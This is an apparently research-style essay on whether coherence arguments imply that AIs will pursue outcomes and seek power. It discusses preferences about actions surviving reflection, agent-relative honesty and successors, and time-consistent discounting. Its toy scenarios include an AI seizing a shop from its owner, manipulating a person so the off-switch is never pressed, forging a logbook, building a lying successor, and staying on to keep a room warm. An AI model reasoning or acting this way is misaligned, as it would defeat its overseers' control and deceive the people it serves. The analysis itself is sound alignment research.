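These examples are a good reason not to rely on a short list of permitted actions to ensure safety. But they don't support the argument from money pumps, because nobody exploited either program's preferences. Having extra memory and crashing rivals were useful because training favoured whatever won.

### Resources are useful for almost anything

Defenders of coherence arguments have a good reply in Omohundro's argument that more space, time, matter and free energy would help with almost any goal. If so, we can assume that an AI values resources without knowing its goal, and agents like the woman with the bus fare would be rare exceptions.

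The critic who called Shah's slogan wildly misleading has developed this reply further. He calls money a "measuring stick" for utility because costs add up across decisions and more money is better, all else equal. If we assume that an agent values money this way, we can work out how much it wants each thing from what it pays for it.

He accepts that some systems maximise utility without caring about any such resource, as when a rock "optimises" for being a rock. But he thinks we needn't worry much about them, because we mainly care about systems that steer part of the world into a small set of states. A system that wastes money or energy will be less effective at this than one that uses the same resources well. He describes this argument as intuitive rather than mathematical, and says we still need a way to recognise what counts as a resource in a world with unfamiliar physics.

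This seems convincing for systems that steer the world into a small set of states, but such systems are already seeking outcomes, or doing something very close to it. The theorems on resource-seeking make a similar assumption by letting an agent rank states or observations but not its own actions. Shah accepted that we can learn something useful from coherence if we assume that an agent has no preferences about how it uses its resources but does have preferences about other things those resources can affect. He wanted to know why an AI would have such preferences.

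Suppose that money is useful for 99% of outcome preferences, and that an AI without any outcome preferences has no use for money. If a given AI has a 90% chance of having outcome preferences, and we know nothing about what they are, the chance that money is useful to it is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. If it has only a 10% chance of having them, the answer is about 10%. Raising the 99% to 100% would hardly change either answer. Most of the disagreement is about whether the chance that an AI has outcome preferences is closer to 90% or 10%, and showing that money has more uses wouldn't settle that.

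## Whether a system with weak goals is pushed toward stronger ones

An AI system could have preferences about outcomes without pursuing them single-mindedly. It might favour a result only some of the time, or favour it while also doing things that get in its way. In 2021 Grace argued that such a system has a reason to become more coherent, and that doing so will usually make it better at seeking outcomes. If she is right, coherence arguments matter even though they don't rule out any behaviour.

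### Why coherence might still change behaviour

Grace accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but she thinks pressure toward coherence can still help us predict how a system will behave. A fact can make some possibilities more likely without ruling any out. For example, someone who lives in Norway could have any hobby, but knowing where they live makes it more likely that they ski.

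Grace thinks Shah's construction shows only that an observer could *describe* any behaviour as coherent. In her view, whether it really is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce it, so pressure toward coherence can still have something to change. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

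Her more realistic example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. It offers to buy one for 5 dollars a week, agrees to pay 7 dollars for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a discount of 1 dollar for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar a week more than the basic price, for morning classes they can't attend. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to weigh them consistently. This doesn't follow if the program just likes agreeing to things.

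A system with weak goals might strengthen them itself, its designers or training might strengthen them, or more coherent competitors might replace it. Grace focuses on the first possibility. Designers may have a reason to change even a perfectly consistent system. If you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for 15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, the two of you have spent 2 dollars more than you needed to.

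Grace guesses that a system that becomes more coherent usually keeps roughly the same aims and pursues them with less waste. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve rather than develop an unrelated desire. It will then get more of what it wanted, much as a company achieves more with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse each other's policies. She also thinks few systems would reform themselves into twitching robots, because AI systems with preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

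### A system that undoes its own reports

Suppose an AI system writes ten reports a day and mildly prefers that they be finished by the evening. It also has a habit of reopening finished reports to adjust the formatting, which it doesn't care about, and each day it leaves three of them open as drafts. If each finished report is worth 1 to the system, it gets 7 a day and would get 10 without the habit. Dropping the habit would take some effort, but the system would lose nothing else it values.

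Like Robert when he cares only about the budget he already has, the system would waste less without gaining any reason to acquire more.

The result is less clear if the system also values reopening reports for its own sake. Suppose it sometimes treats reopening a report as worth half a finished report and sometimes as worth two. It has a reason to settle on one value, but either would make it coherent and keep it close to its original preferences. If it settles on a half, it will stop reopening reports and finish all ten. If it settles on two, it will reopen all ten and finish none, because each reopening is worth two finished reports and loses only one. Grace's guess that reform strengthens outcome-seeking therefore depends on outcome preferences usually prevailing in such conflicts, which coherence alone doesn't guarantee.

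A pure twitcher gains nothing by changing its behaviour, because it has no preferences that its twitching could frustrate. Any change would also lower its score under the utility function that fits its behaviour. Grace's twitching creature, Alex, is different because she supposes that it has real preferences, and that they don't favour this exact series of twitches. Alex might want to reach the window one moment and the door the next, and so reach neither. If it can notice this and choose one, it will stop twitching.

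### The step from intelligence to any goals at all

Shah replied that he had been criticizing a different argument, one that starts from intelligence and coherence alone. He thinks the argument does work if we also assume from the start that the agent cares about fairly simple things.

Grace then distinguished two senses of having goals. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The full argument would be that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, that anything with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones, and that superintelligent machines will therefore have strong goals. Shah agreed that the step from weak to strong goals makes sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect is. He thought the step from intelligence to weak goals was relatively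 poorly supported, and his original point had been that this step doesn't follow from mathematics or logic. Grace had read his essay as denying the step from weak to strong goals, because she had thought coherence arguments were only ever about that step.

Shah thought that whether a superintelligent AI cares about anything depends on how people build it. He doubted that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies a large collection of rules, would care about anything, and he was unsure about the language model GPT-3. His objection concerned which arguments people could use to support their estimate of whether goal-directed systems will be built, and he didn't think it should greatly change the estimate itself.

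*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of language models. A model that has only learned to match the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed, but it typically becomes goal-directed when developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. On this account, having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that preferred losing could use the same knowledge of chess. This supports Shah's view, because intelligence doesn't determine which of the two a system prefers, or whether it prefers either. If a system's first goals usually come from training, weak goals may still be common, but pressure toward coherence didn't produce them.

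### What counts as a preference inside a machine

Ngo thought Grace had strengthened the wrong part of the argument. He thought it needed an explanation of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser more than it needed better evidence that advanced AI will become coherent. Grace appeals to preferences inside the system, but says in a note that she isn't sure what counts as a preference. She suggests it may depend on whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies. He didn't know what Grace's claim about weak goals meant, and doubted that anyone else did, though he didn't think it was false.

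Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove that having more points is always good in certain games, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but the theorems wouldn't explain what health is. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that proving doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system might help doctors set priorities, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to design advanced AI.

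This is a serious problem for the reports example. We stipulated that finishing reports was a preference and reopening them was a habit. In a neural network, both might just be tendencies to act. If we called reopening the preference and finishing the habit, the same argument would predict that the system will stop finishing reports. We need a way to tell which tendency the system would keep.

Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hoped to solve the problem by allowing only utility functions that fit plausible assumptions about how a system thinks. Ngo doubted this would work, because early AI researchers had failed badly at translating internal concepts into formal symbols. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that attributing goals is only a matter of interpretation. It appeals to formal measures of goal-directedness, which make the interpretation explicit. But such a measure can show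 only how well "wants finished reports" predicts the system's behaviour now, not whether the system would keep that aim when it conflicts with another.

Grace didn't reply to Ngo in that discussion, but she returned to the problem in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wrote that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that economic pressure, training and coherence may not all favour the same kind of it. She used the word *pseudo-agents* for machines that push toward particular goals without maximising a utility function. A thermostat is a very simple example. A better thermostat might also control the windows, and a machine much closer to a utility maximiser might build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Exact utility maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so people are pseudo-agents too.

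She also described a robot that follows a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules to tidy a house. It might do this reliably without looking for new ways to keep the house tidy. She saw no pressure on it to become more coherent unless some of its rules led it to examine and change itself. This narrows her earlier claim considerably, because the robot tends to bring about an outcome without being under that pressure.

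### Would an incoherent agent rather be coherent?

An agent that can revise itself still needs a reason to become more coherent rather than less. Grace had assumed it has one, although she noted in the 2021 essay that this wasn't clear to her. She explained the difficulty in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* We call the fruit trader's three missing cents a loss, but the trader considered every swap an improvement, so why should it reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

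Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also between an apple and 2 dollars. It will swap four apples for 4 dollars at the first rate, then swap the 4 dollars for two apples at the second. Since it was indifferent at each step, two apples seem to be as good as four. It would be equally willing to make the swaps in reverse. The problem spreads to other goods, since a loaf of bread worth 2 dollars is worth both one apple and two. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent can justify valuing anything at any amount, it can call becoming either more or less coherent an improvement.

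One reply to her post uses the example of plates offered as prizes. Many people might prefer five lovely plates and ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because they get more plates. They might prefer five acceptable plates to that mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and the five lovely plates to the acceptable ones for the same reason. If each switch costs 25 cents, three switches return them to the lovely plates with 75 cents less. The commenter expects them to notice this by comparing what they have now with what they had before the three switches. Their circular taste in plates doesn't affect that comparison, because the plates are the same and only the money has changed.

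This seems the best answer, but it works only if the agent trusts that direct comparison more than the series of swaps. The agent with the apples can compare four apples directly with two and decide that four are better, but its exchange rates still imply that two are just as good. People usually trust the direct comparison, and an AI might too, but the axioms don't determine which of its conflicting judgements an agent should give up. The agent must also care about what it ends up with, unlike the restaurant customer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* who pays to swap pizzas just to make the waiter run back and forth.

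The same commenter argued that people learn to notice when their preferences work against each other, because fixing the conflict lets them satisfy all of those preferences better. This fits the plates example, because the extra money can serve other aims. But fixing the conflict doesn't help an agent that cares only about three fruits and prefers them in a circle. Dropping any one of its preferences means acting against that preference, and the agent has no other aim that would benefit.

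Evolution can push an agent toward coherent preferences without determining what the agent has reason to do. But, as Omohundro noted, it corrects only the mistakes that come up, so it could leave a creature with circular preferences among options it never had to choose between.

### Why beliefs are easier to repair

The question has a clearer answer for beliefs. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, the philosopher Jason Konek discusses Joshua, who gives a coin a probability of 0.2 of landing heads and 0.2 of landing tails. Joshua would sell two tickets for 20 cents each, one that pays 1 dollar on heads and one that pays 1 dollar on tails. Someone who buys both is sure to collect a dollar, so Joshua loses 60 cents however the coin lands. If he raises both probabilities to 0.5, this loss disappears. His inaccuracy, measured as the sum of the two probabilities' squared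 errors, also falls from 0.68 to 0.50 whichever side comes up.

This gives Joshua a reason to become more coherent that doesn't depend on his own incoherent opinions, because we measure his accuracy against how the coin lands. There is no obvious equivalent for preferences, since losing money matters only to an agent that values money.

Even for beliefs, not every step toward coherence is an improvement. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he gives tails a probability of only 0.5, so his probabilities don't add up to 1. One bet pays him 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his probability for heads, he correctly chooses the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8 for the first. He could become coherent by raising that probability to 0.5, but once it passed one third he would switch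 to the worse bet. He should raise his probability for tails to 0.8 instead. Konek shows that some route toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both the accuracy of beliefs and how well they guide action, provided that the measures of the two are similar enough, but an agent might take another route. Babic found that ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an agent revises its beliefs in response to new data, can make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on the data.

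Attempts to repair preferences can fail too. Grace imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. The cycle remains, so she considers the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. They are slightly better by one measure. If the system pays a cent for each improvement and swaps equally good fruit for free, going round the cycle used to cost three cents and now costs two. Grace suspects, but doesn't know, that repairs usually make a system more coherent.

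### What the force needs

A system with weak goals is pushed toward stronger ones only if it can revise itself and already has some preferences about outcomes that its inconsistencies frustrate. According to AI Impacts, revising itself requires the system to detect the inconsistency, be motivated by the prospect of loss to fix it, and be able to alter its preferences. A system could instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss was equivalent to a series of good trades. Designers could make the changes themselves, but they would mainly be trying to make the system do what they want.

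The losses must also be large enough to justify the effort. Suppose the report-writing system must give up 12 finished reports to find and remove its habit, and then finishes 3 more reports a day. It breaks even after four days and is 78 reports ahead after thirty. If it will run for only three days, it should keep the habit. It may also find a solution that takes less effort than becoming coherent. One reader of Grace's essay suggested that a system could install a quick fix for one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure to change anything else. A system could also refuse all trades between the goods it values consistently and the goods it doesn't, as people do when they won't put a price on something sacred.

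An incoherent agent's losses also depend on whether other agents are there to exploit it. Omohundro expected competitors to look for each other's irrationalities, and *Agency and Coherence* adds that in an environment without other agents, situations that exploit incoherence arise only by chance. Most machine learning models train alone, so they face less pressure toward coherence during training than they would among competitors.

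The pressure hasn't made people coherent. They still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace takes this as evidence that the pressure on us is fairly weak, but she warns against assuming that it will be equally weak for AI, since machines may be easier to change. Machines can't become perfectly coherent either, because, as Levine notes, the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. The sceptical essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks for demonstrations of systems that actually become more coherent as they get larger or train for longer. Grace agrees that it is an empirical question how quickly a given system would change and how goal-directed it would have to become to cause a disaster.

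## Whether preferences about actions survive reflection

An agent can be coherent without caring only about results. Suppose an AI system sells second-hand bicycles for a shop. It wants to have sold many bicycles, which is an *outcome preference*, a preference about how the world ends up after it acts. It would also rather not lie to customers, which is a *process preference*, a preference about what happens along the way. If it always treats one lie as equally bad as five lost sales, it can satisfy all four axioms, and there is no incoherence for the force that Grace described to correct. The system might still lose its dislike of lying through *reflection*, in which an agent examines and revises its own preferences, modifies itself or builds a successor.

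### The restaurant customer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* in 2021. An agent with what Byrnes calls a preference over future states chooses between courses of action based only on the state of the world after it has finished acting, typically long after. Other kinds of preference can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

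Byrnes reuses an example from Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, in which a customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, a cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and a cent to get back to onion. Yudkowsky treats the three cents as wasted, which assumes that the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. Byrnes supposes instead that the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. If each trip is worth ten cents to him, he is 27 cents ahead after three swaps.

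A running waiter is also a state of the world, but the running is over by the time the customer has finished, and Byrnes's test is whether moments during the course of action play a big part in the decision. The number of later dates doesn't matter, so someone who cares only about the world in the years 3000 and 4000 still has only preferences over future states.

Byrnes thought an AI could have both kinds of preference. In his sketch, an AI that makes paperclips gives each possible plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and the other how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan with the highest combined score. The second score expresses a process preference, because humans *remain* in control only if they are in control the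 whole time. If the AI only wanted humans to end up in control, it could take control away now and give it back much later.

### Would outcome preferences win?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) discusses the argument that when an AI with preferences about both outcomes and actions reflects, its outcome preferences will suppress the others. He calls this the internal competition argument. He also considers whether two pressures from outside the agent, competition between AIs and the training process, would have the same effect. He originally wrote that Yudkowsky expects AI to care only about outcomes, but added a caveat after a commenter disputed that reading.

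A commenter on the 2021 essay argued that if a constraint isn't part of what an AI is optimising for, a powerful enough AI will find a way around the constraint or remove it. The argument is appealing. As our bicycle system gets cleverer, it notices more sales it could have made by lying, and each one seems to be a reason to get around its dislike of lying or get rid of it.

Byrnes thinks the argument is probably wrong or at least overstated. He complains that people talk about "optimization pressure" as if it were a force acting on the AI from outside. In his view, only the AI is optimizing, and it will pursue what it wants by methods it wants to use. He also objects to treating a process preference as a rule that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may put all their intelligence and creativity into being one.

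We can make the first of these replies more exact. Let O be the value the system gives to its sales and P the negative value it gives to its lies, so that it ranks plans by

$$U = O + P.$$

Suppose the system considers deleting P. If it keeps both terms, its future self will choose the plan with the highest U. If it deletes P, its future self will choose the plan with the highest O, which can't have a higher U than the first plan. So by its current standard, deleting P never leads to better choices and may lead to worse ones. This is basically Omohundro's reason for expecting an AI to protect its utility function, and it applies equally to preferences about actions. Byrnes argued informally in 2021 that a plan to stop being controllable would score very badly on "humans will remain in control", so the AI wouldn't choose it, although it might make the change by accident.

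The calculation assumes that P is part of what the system is trying to maximise. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thought a pure process preference is more like disgust at picking up insects. You may not want to lose your disgust, but you're happy to find someone else to pick up the insects, or to build a machine that does it. If the disgust got in the way of something important, you might decide to get rid of it. The commenter suggested that our objection to committing murder seems sturdier because outcome preferences, such as wanting people not to suffer or die, strongly support it.

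Whether a dislike of lying would survive reflection depends on whether it's more like friendship or disgust. As with the system that kept reopening its finished reports, the axioms don't determine which of two conflicting tendencies a machine would keep.

The same commenter defended the worry about loopholes. An agent that sincerely cares about a rule and about other things will look for plans that satisfy all of them, and some of those plans will be strange, though the agent will see them as just clever solutions. Suppose a bicycle's only previous owner was a hire company, and 400 people have ridden it. If the bicycle system dislikes only false statements, it can tell customers that the bicycle has had "one previous owner" without any conflict between its preferences.

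Byrnes accepts that unfamiliar cases are a hard open problem. He imagines Sally and Ahmed, who both work to save the rainforest. Sally would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe the forest was safe. But she and Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving it. A very capable AI could think of many more such options. Its process preference might survive reflection and still permit things its designers meant to rule out.

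### How to turn a rule into a ranking

Building a successor raises a separate problem, because a preference can refer to the agent that has it. Moral philosophers have studied this kind of self-reference in work on *consequentializing*, which means rewriting a moral theory so that it tells people to bring about the best outcome.

According to Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), consequentializing a theory means taking whatever it counts as relevant to whether an act is right and treating that as relevant to how good the outcome is. James Dreier had described the same strategy in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. This requires a broad definition of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that it's now standard to include everything that would be the case if someone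 performed the act, including the act itself. Shah did the same when he put actions into histories. With outcomes defined this way, "don't lie" is as easy to write as a ranking of outcomes as "sell many bicycles".

An absolute ban is slightly harder to reconcile with the axioms. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) rewrites a ban on lying as each agent giving infinite disvalue to her own lies. Someone with those values would violate the continuity axiom, since she wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of lying to gain an extra sale. Bales found no money pump against violations of continuity, so this needn't expose her to a sure loss. An agent that gives each lie a large but finite penalty can satisfy all four axioms.

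It matters that the disvalue attaches to her *own* lies. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. Most people think he shouldn't. To get this answer from a ranking of outcomes, philosophers usually let the ranking vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Such a ranking is called *agent-relative*, while one that is the same for everybody is called *agent-neutral*.

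*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) shows that no single ranking of possible worlds can match what everyone should do if each person must avoid violating rights. Suppose that in one world you violate somebody's rights and I violate nobody's, and in another world it's the other way round. I should choose the first world and you should choose the second, but a single ranking can't put each world above the other.

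Brown also considers whether we might all be maximising the same thing, each in our own way. Two runners in a race both aim at winning, even though one runner's success is the other's failure. To capture this idea, he tries ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person in it. But far too many different rankings produce the right choices, because nobody ever has to choose between a pair centred on me and a pair centred on you. He therefore rejects the idea and concludes that, on such views, each of us should maximise a different good.

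Pressure toward coherent preferences doesn't stop an AI from having agent-relative preferences, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each agent its own utility function. Agent-relative preferences become a problem when one agent builds another.

### A successor that lies

The commenter who brought up disgust thought that process preferences need "extra machinery" to reach an AI's successors. An AI that prefers not to commit murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same preference. But an AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants this too, since that successor will help keep more people alive.

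To see why, suppose the bicycle system has four options and any lies will begin tomorrow. Its utility is 1 point for each sale minus 5 points for each lie that counts. The last three columns show its utility for each option, depending on which lies count.

| What the system does | Sales | Lies from tomorrow | Only its own lies today count | All its own lies count | Everyone's lies count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
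| Stays as it is | 100 | None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deletes its dislike of lying | 120 | 20, by the system | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Builds an honest successor | 110 | None | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Builds a lying successor | 130 | 20, by the successor | 130 | 130 | 30 |

The first two utility columns are agent-relative and the last is agent-neutral. If only today's lies count, the system does better by deleting its dislike of lying than by staying as it is. The argument that it would protect P doesn't apply here, because that argument relied on P covering future lies. If all its own lies count, the system won't make itself a liar, but its best option is to build a successor that lies. Only the agent-neutral preference makes the honest successor the best option.

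In the middle case, the system wouldn't gain by copying its preference into the successor word for word. The "I" in "I don't lie" would then refer to the successor, and the original doesn't mind if the successor lies. Similarly, a runner who wants to win has no reason to want her opponent to want to win.

If designers gave an AI system the agent-neutral version instead, the system would have a different preference, which could lead it to lie. Suppose a rival shop will tell two lies tomorrow unless our system tells one today. If only its own lies count, the system loses 5 points by lying and none by refusing, so it refuses. If everyone's lies count, it loses 5 points by lying and 10 by refusing, so it lies. Abe faced the same problem. Brown cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the same objection to a "utilitarianism of rights", which would require violating one person's rights to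 prevent two other violations.

The table also shows no reason for a system with the agent-relative preference to *adopt* the agent-neutral one, since doing so would make some of its choices worse by its present standard. According to the successor argument, agent-relative preferences will tend to get lost when one system hands over to another.

One of Byrnes's replies was that people have an intuitive notion of responsibility that might prevent this. By that notion, someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. He wasn't sure whether the notion has loopholes, or whether someone who thought about it hard enough would still accept it.

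In our example, if the system counts lies told by anything it builds, the lying successor scores 30 and the honest one scores 110, so it builds the honest one. It still doesn't count the rival shop's lies, so it won't lie to prevent them. It would also prefer a successor that is careful about what it builds in turn, because the original system would share responsibility for the lies those later systems told. So a process preference can survive a handover while remaining agent-relative, but somebody has to build this wider sense of responsibility into the original system.

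Another commenter suggested that honesty might be enough if people asked for the right thing. Suppose the shop's owner tells the system to build an honest successor, and to say so if it won't really try. A system with integrity would either do the job or admit that it wouldn't. The first commenter agreed that this would probably pass the preference on, but doubted that we know how to build integrity that lasts as an AI learns more and discovers new options.

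### Conditions that must hold throughout

Byrnes's other answer was a preference that the world *continuously* keep some property. Suppose the bicycle system prefers that the owner stay in charge of her shop. This preference doesn't mention the system, so the system has a reason to build successors with the same preference. But the preference isn't only about the distant future.

Byrnes compares two AIs. The first wants you to end up with power, so its best plan might be to lock you up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over to you later. The second wants you to keep power all along. Presumably it would be *corrigible*, meaning it would let you switch it off or change its goals. He presents this as a toy example and says it isn't a plan for making AI safe.

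The commenter would still call the second AI a consequentialist, because it chooses its actions mainly for their consequences. This dispute is partly about what "consequentialist" means. It is more useful to ask whether a preference for a continuing condition avoids instrumental convergence, and Byrnes thinks it avoids at least some.

In general, I don't think a preference for some condition to continue keeps an AI from seeking power. Grace's machine, which builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, has this kind of preference. It has a reason to stay switched on, secure its fuel and keep people away from the controls, and it would build successors that do the same. Turner's count supports this, since more of the shuffled utility functions favoured staying on when they ranked whole series of observations than when they ranked only the final state. Byrnes's example seems safer because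 the AI would break the condition it wants to continue if it took power from the owner.

Even with the right condition, a lot depends on how the AI adds up the score. Suppose that each year there's a 10% chance that a fraudster takes the shop from its owner for good. The AI can prevent this by seizing the shop for the first three years and then handing it back, with no further risk. If it counts the years out of ten in which she is in charge, seizing the shop scores 7. Leaving her in charge scores

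$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10} \approx 5.9,$$

so the AI seizes the shop. If it cares only about whether she is in charge for all ten years, seizing the shop scores 0 and leaving her in charge scores 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. It then leaves her alone. But if the fraudster succeeds in the second year, nothing the AI does can raise its score any more, so it has no reason to help her get the shop back.

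We could try to avoid both problems by penalising the AI only for years in which *it* keeps her from being in charge, and giving it a small reward for each year in which she is in charge. If the penalty is large enough, the AI won't seize the shop, but it will still have a reason to help her get the shop back. But the penalty is agent-relative, so it won't restrain a successor unless the AI also treats itself as responsible for what it builds.

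It is also hard to say what it means for someone to be in charge. In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes tried ranking three histories. The best is that you don't press the off-switch, the next best is that you press it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that you press it and the AI stays on. A commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate you into not pressing the switch. You want the AI to turn off *because* you pressed it. If you never press the switch in ten years, whether you were in charge depends on what would have happened if you had, so the same series of events could fit either answer. Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind does involve cause and effect and what would have happened otherwise, but he couldn't write it down mathematically.

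Another commenter wondered whether preferences about the final state could serve the same purpose if the world recorded everything that happened. Suppose the AI wants a logbook to show after the ten years that the owner was always in charge. Byrnes considered two extreme cases. If the AI can alter the logbook, it will forge the entries, which is ordinary goal-seeking. If nobody can alter it, the logbook works like the perfect record of the past discussed earlier, and the AI is effectively ranking whole histories.

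Some philosophers also doubt that rules about actions have to be agent-relative. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that moral theories built on such rules have agent-neutral versions. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (Howard, 2022) defends a form of agent-neutral consequentialism as consistent with constraints like Abe's. If either is right, there may be more ways to write a process preference that an AI would pass on.

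Byrnes made the related point, in the comments on his essay, that whether a preference refers to a particular agent is independent of whether it is purely about future states, so all four combinations are possible. "I never lie" and "Nobody ever lies" are both about what happens along the way, but only the first refers to a particular agent. "I end up owning the shop" and "The town ends up with a thousand more cyclists" are both about a final state, and again only the first refers to a particular agent.

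Reflection may well favour preferences that refer to no particular agent, at least among systems that build successors. But that would favour the preference that nobody ever lies as much as the preference about the thousand cyclists. It would also count against some preferences about outcomes. For example, a system that wants to own the shop has no reason to build a successor that wants to own it instead.

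## Whether consistency over time requires long-term goals

Even if an AI system never builds a successor, its later self acts as one, because that later self will make the future choices. *Being serious about non-commitment*, a paper on the mathematics of planning, treats a person's later self and a country's next government as posing the same problem, since either may refuse to carry out the plan it inherits.

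An agent has *time consistency* if its later preferences agree with its earlier plans. This looks like coherence extended over time, so an agent that reflects might well want it. If only agents with long-term goals could have it, reflection would push agents toward such goals, which are one of the assumptions behind arguments that AIs will seek power. The assumption matters because a robot that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to stay switched on for them.

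### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose an agent can have 10 points on day 10 or 12 points on day 11, and it values a reward R that is t days away at R/(1 + t). On day 0, the 10 points are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 12 points are worth 12/12, or 1.00, so the agent plans to wait for the 12. On day 10, the 10 points are available immediately and worth 10, while the 12 points are a day away and worth 6. The agent now takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new and likes points as much as it did on day 0.

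People also reverse their preferences as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have 100 dollars that day than 110 dollars the next.

An agent that discounts exponentially doesn't have this problem. If it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay, then on day 0 the 10 points are worth 3.49 and the 12 points are worth 3.77. On day 10, they are worth 10 and 10.8. The later reward is worth 8% more on both days. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains that the exponential weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts. Each day that passes therefore raises the value of both options by the same factor, which doesn't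 happen with the weights 1/(1 + t).

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on following it. He distinguished two reasons for giving a date more weight. A person might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it's his birthday, or because it's soon. The first reason stays the same as the date approaches, but the second gets stronger. Strotz proved that if weights depend on how far away a date is, the person will keep following his plans only if he discounts the future at a constant rate.

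To prove this, we count time in whole days and let w<sub>t</sub> be the weight on a reward t days away. Today, the ratio of the weight on day t + 1 to the weight on day t is w<sub>t+1</sub>/w<sub>t</sub>. Tomorrow both dates will be a day nearer, so this ratio will be w<sub>t</sub>/w<sub>t−1</sub>. The agent will weigh the two dates as it does today only if these ratios are equal. If they are equal for every t, each weight is the previous one multiplied by a constant γ, so w<sub>t</sub> = w<sub>0</sub>γ<sup>t</sup>.

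The constant γ can be very small. If it is 0.01, a reward of 1,000 points four days away is worth 0.00001 points today. An agent with this constant never changes its plans, but it hardly cares about anything after tomorrow.

### What a later self must keep

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to change in any way as the agent gets older. Let d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup> be the weight that the agent's self at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α<sub>k</sub> such that

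$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

A later self's weights on the remaining dates must be proportional to the first self's weights on those dates. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, but changing the proportions between them can.

The reversal happens because the relative weights of days 10 and 11 change. On day 0, the weight on day 11 is 11/12 of the weight on day 10, so the day-0 self will wait the extra day for a reward more than about 1.09 times as large. On day 10, the weight on day 11 is only half the weight on day 10, so the day-10 self will wait only for a reward more than twice as large. The reward of 12 is 1.2 times as large as the reward of 10, so the two selves disagree about whether to wait for it. Whenever the proportions change, the earlier and later selves will disagree about some pair of rewards.

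Time consistency limits how an agent's weights on future dates can change from one self to the next, but it doesn't require the agent to give any weight to the distant future. The first self can have any weights, including zero for every date after next Friday. If the later selves keep those weights, the agent is time-consistent.

### Three short-sighted agents

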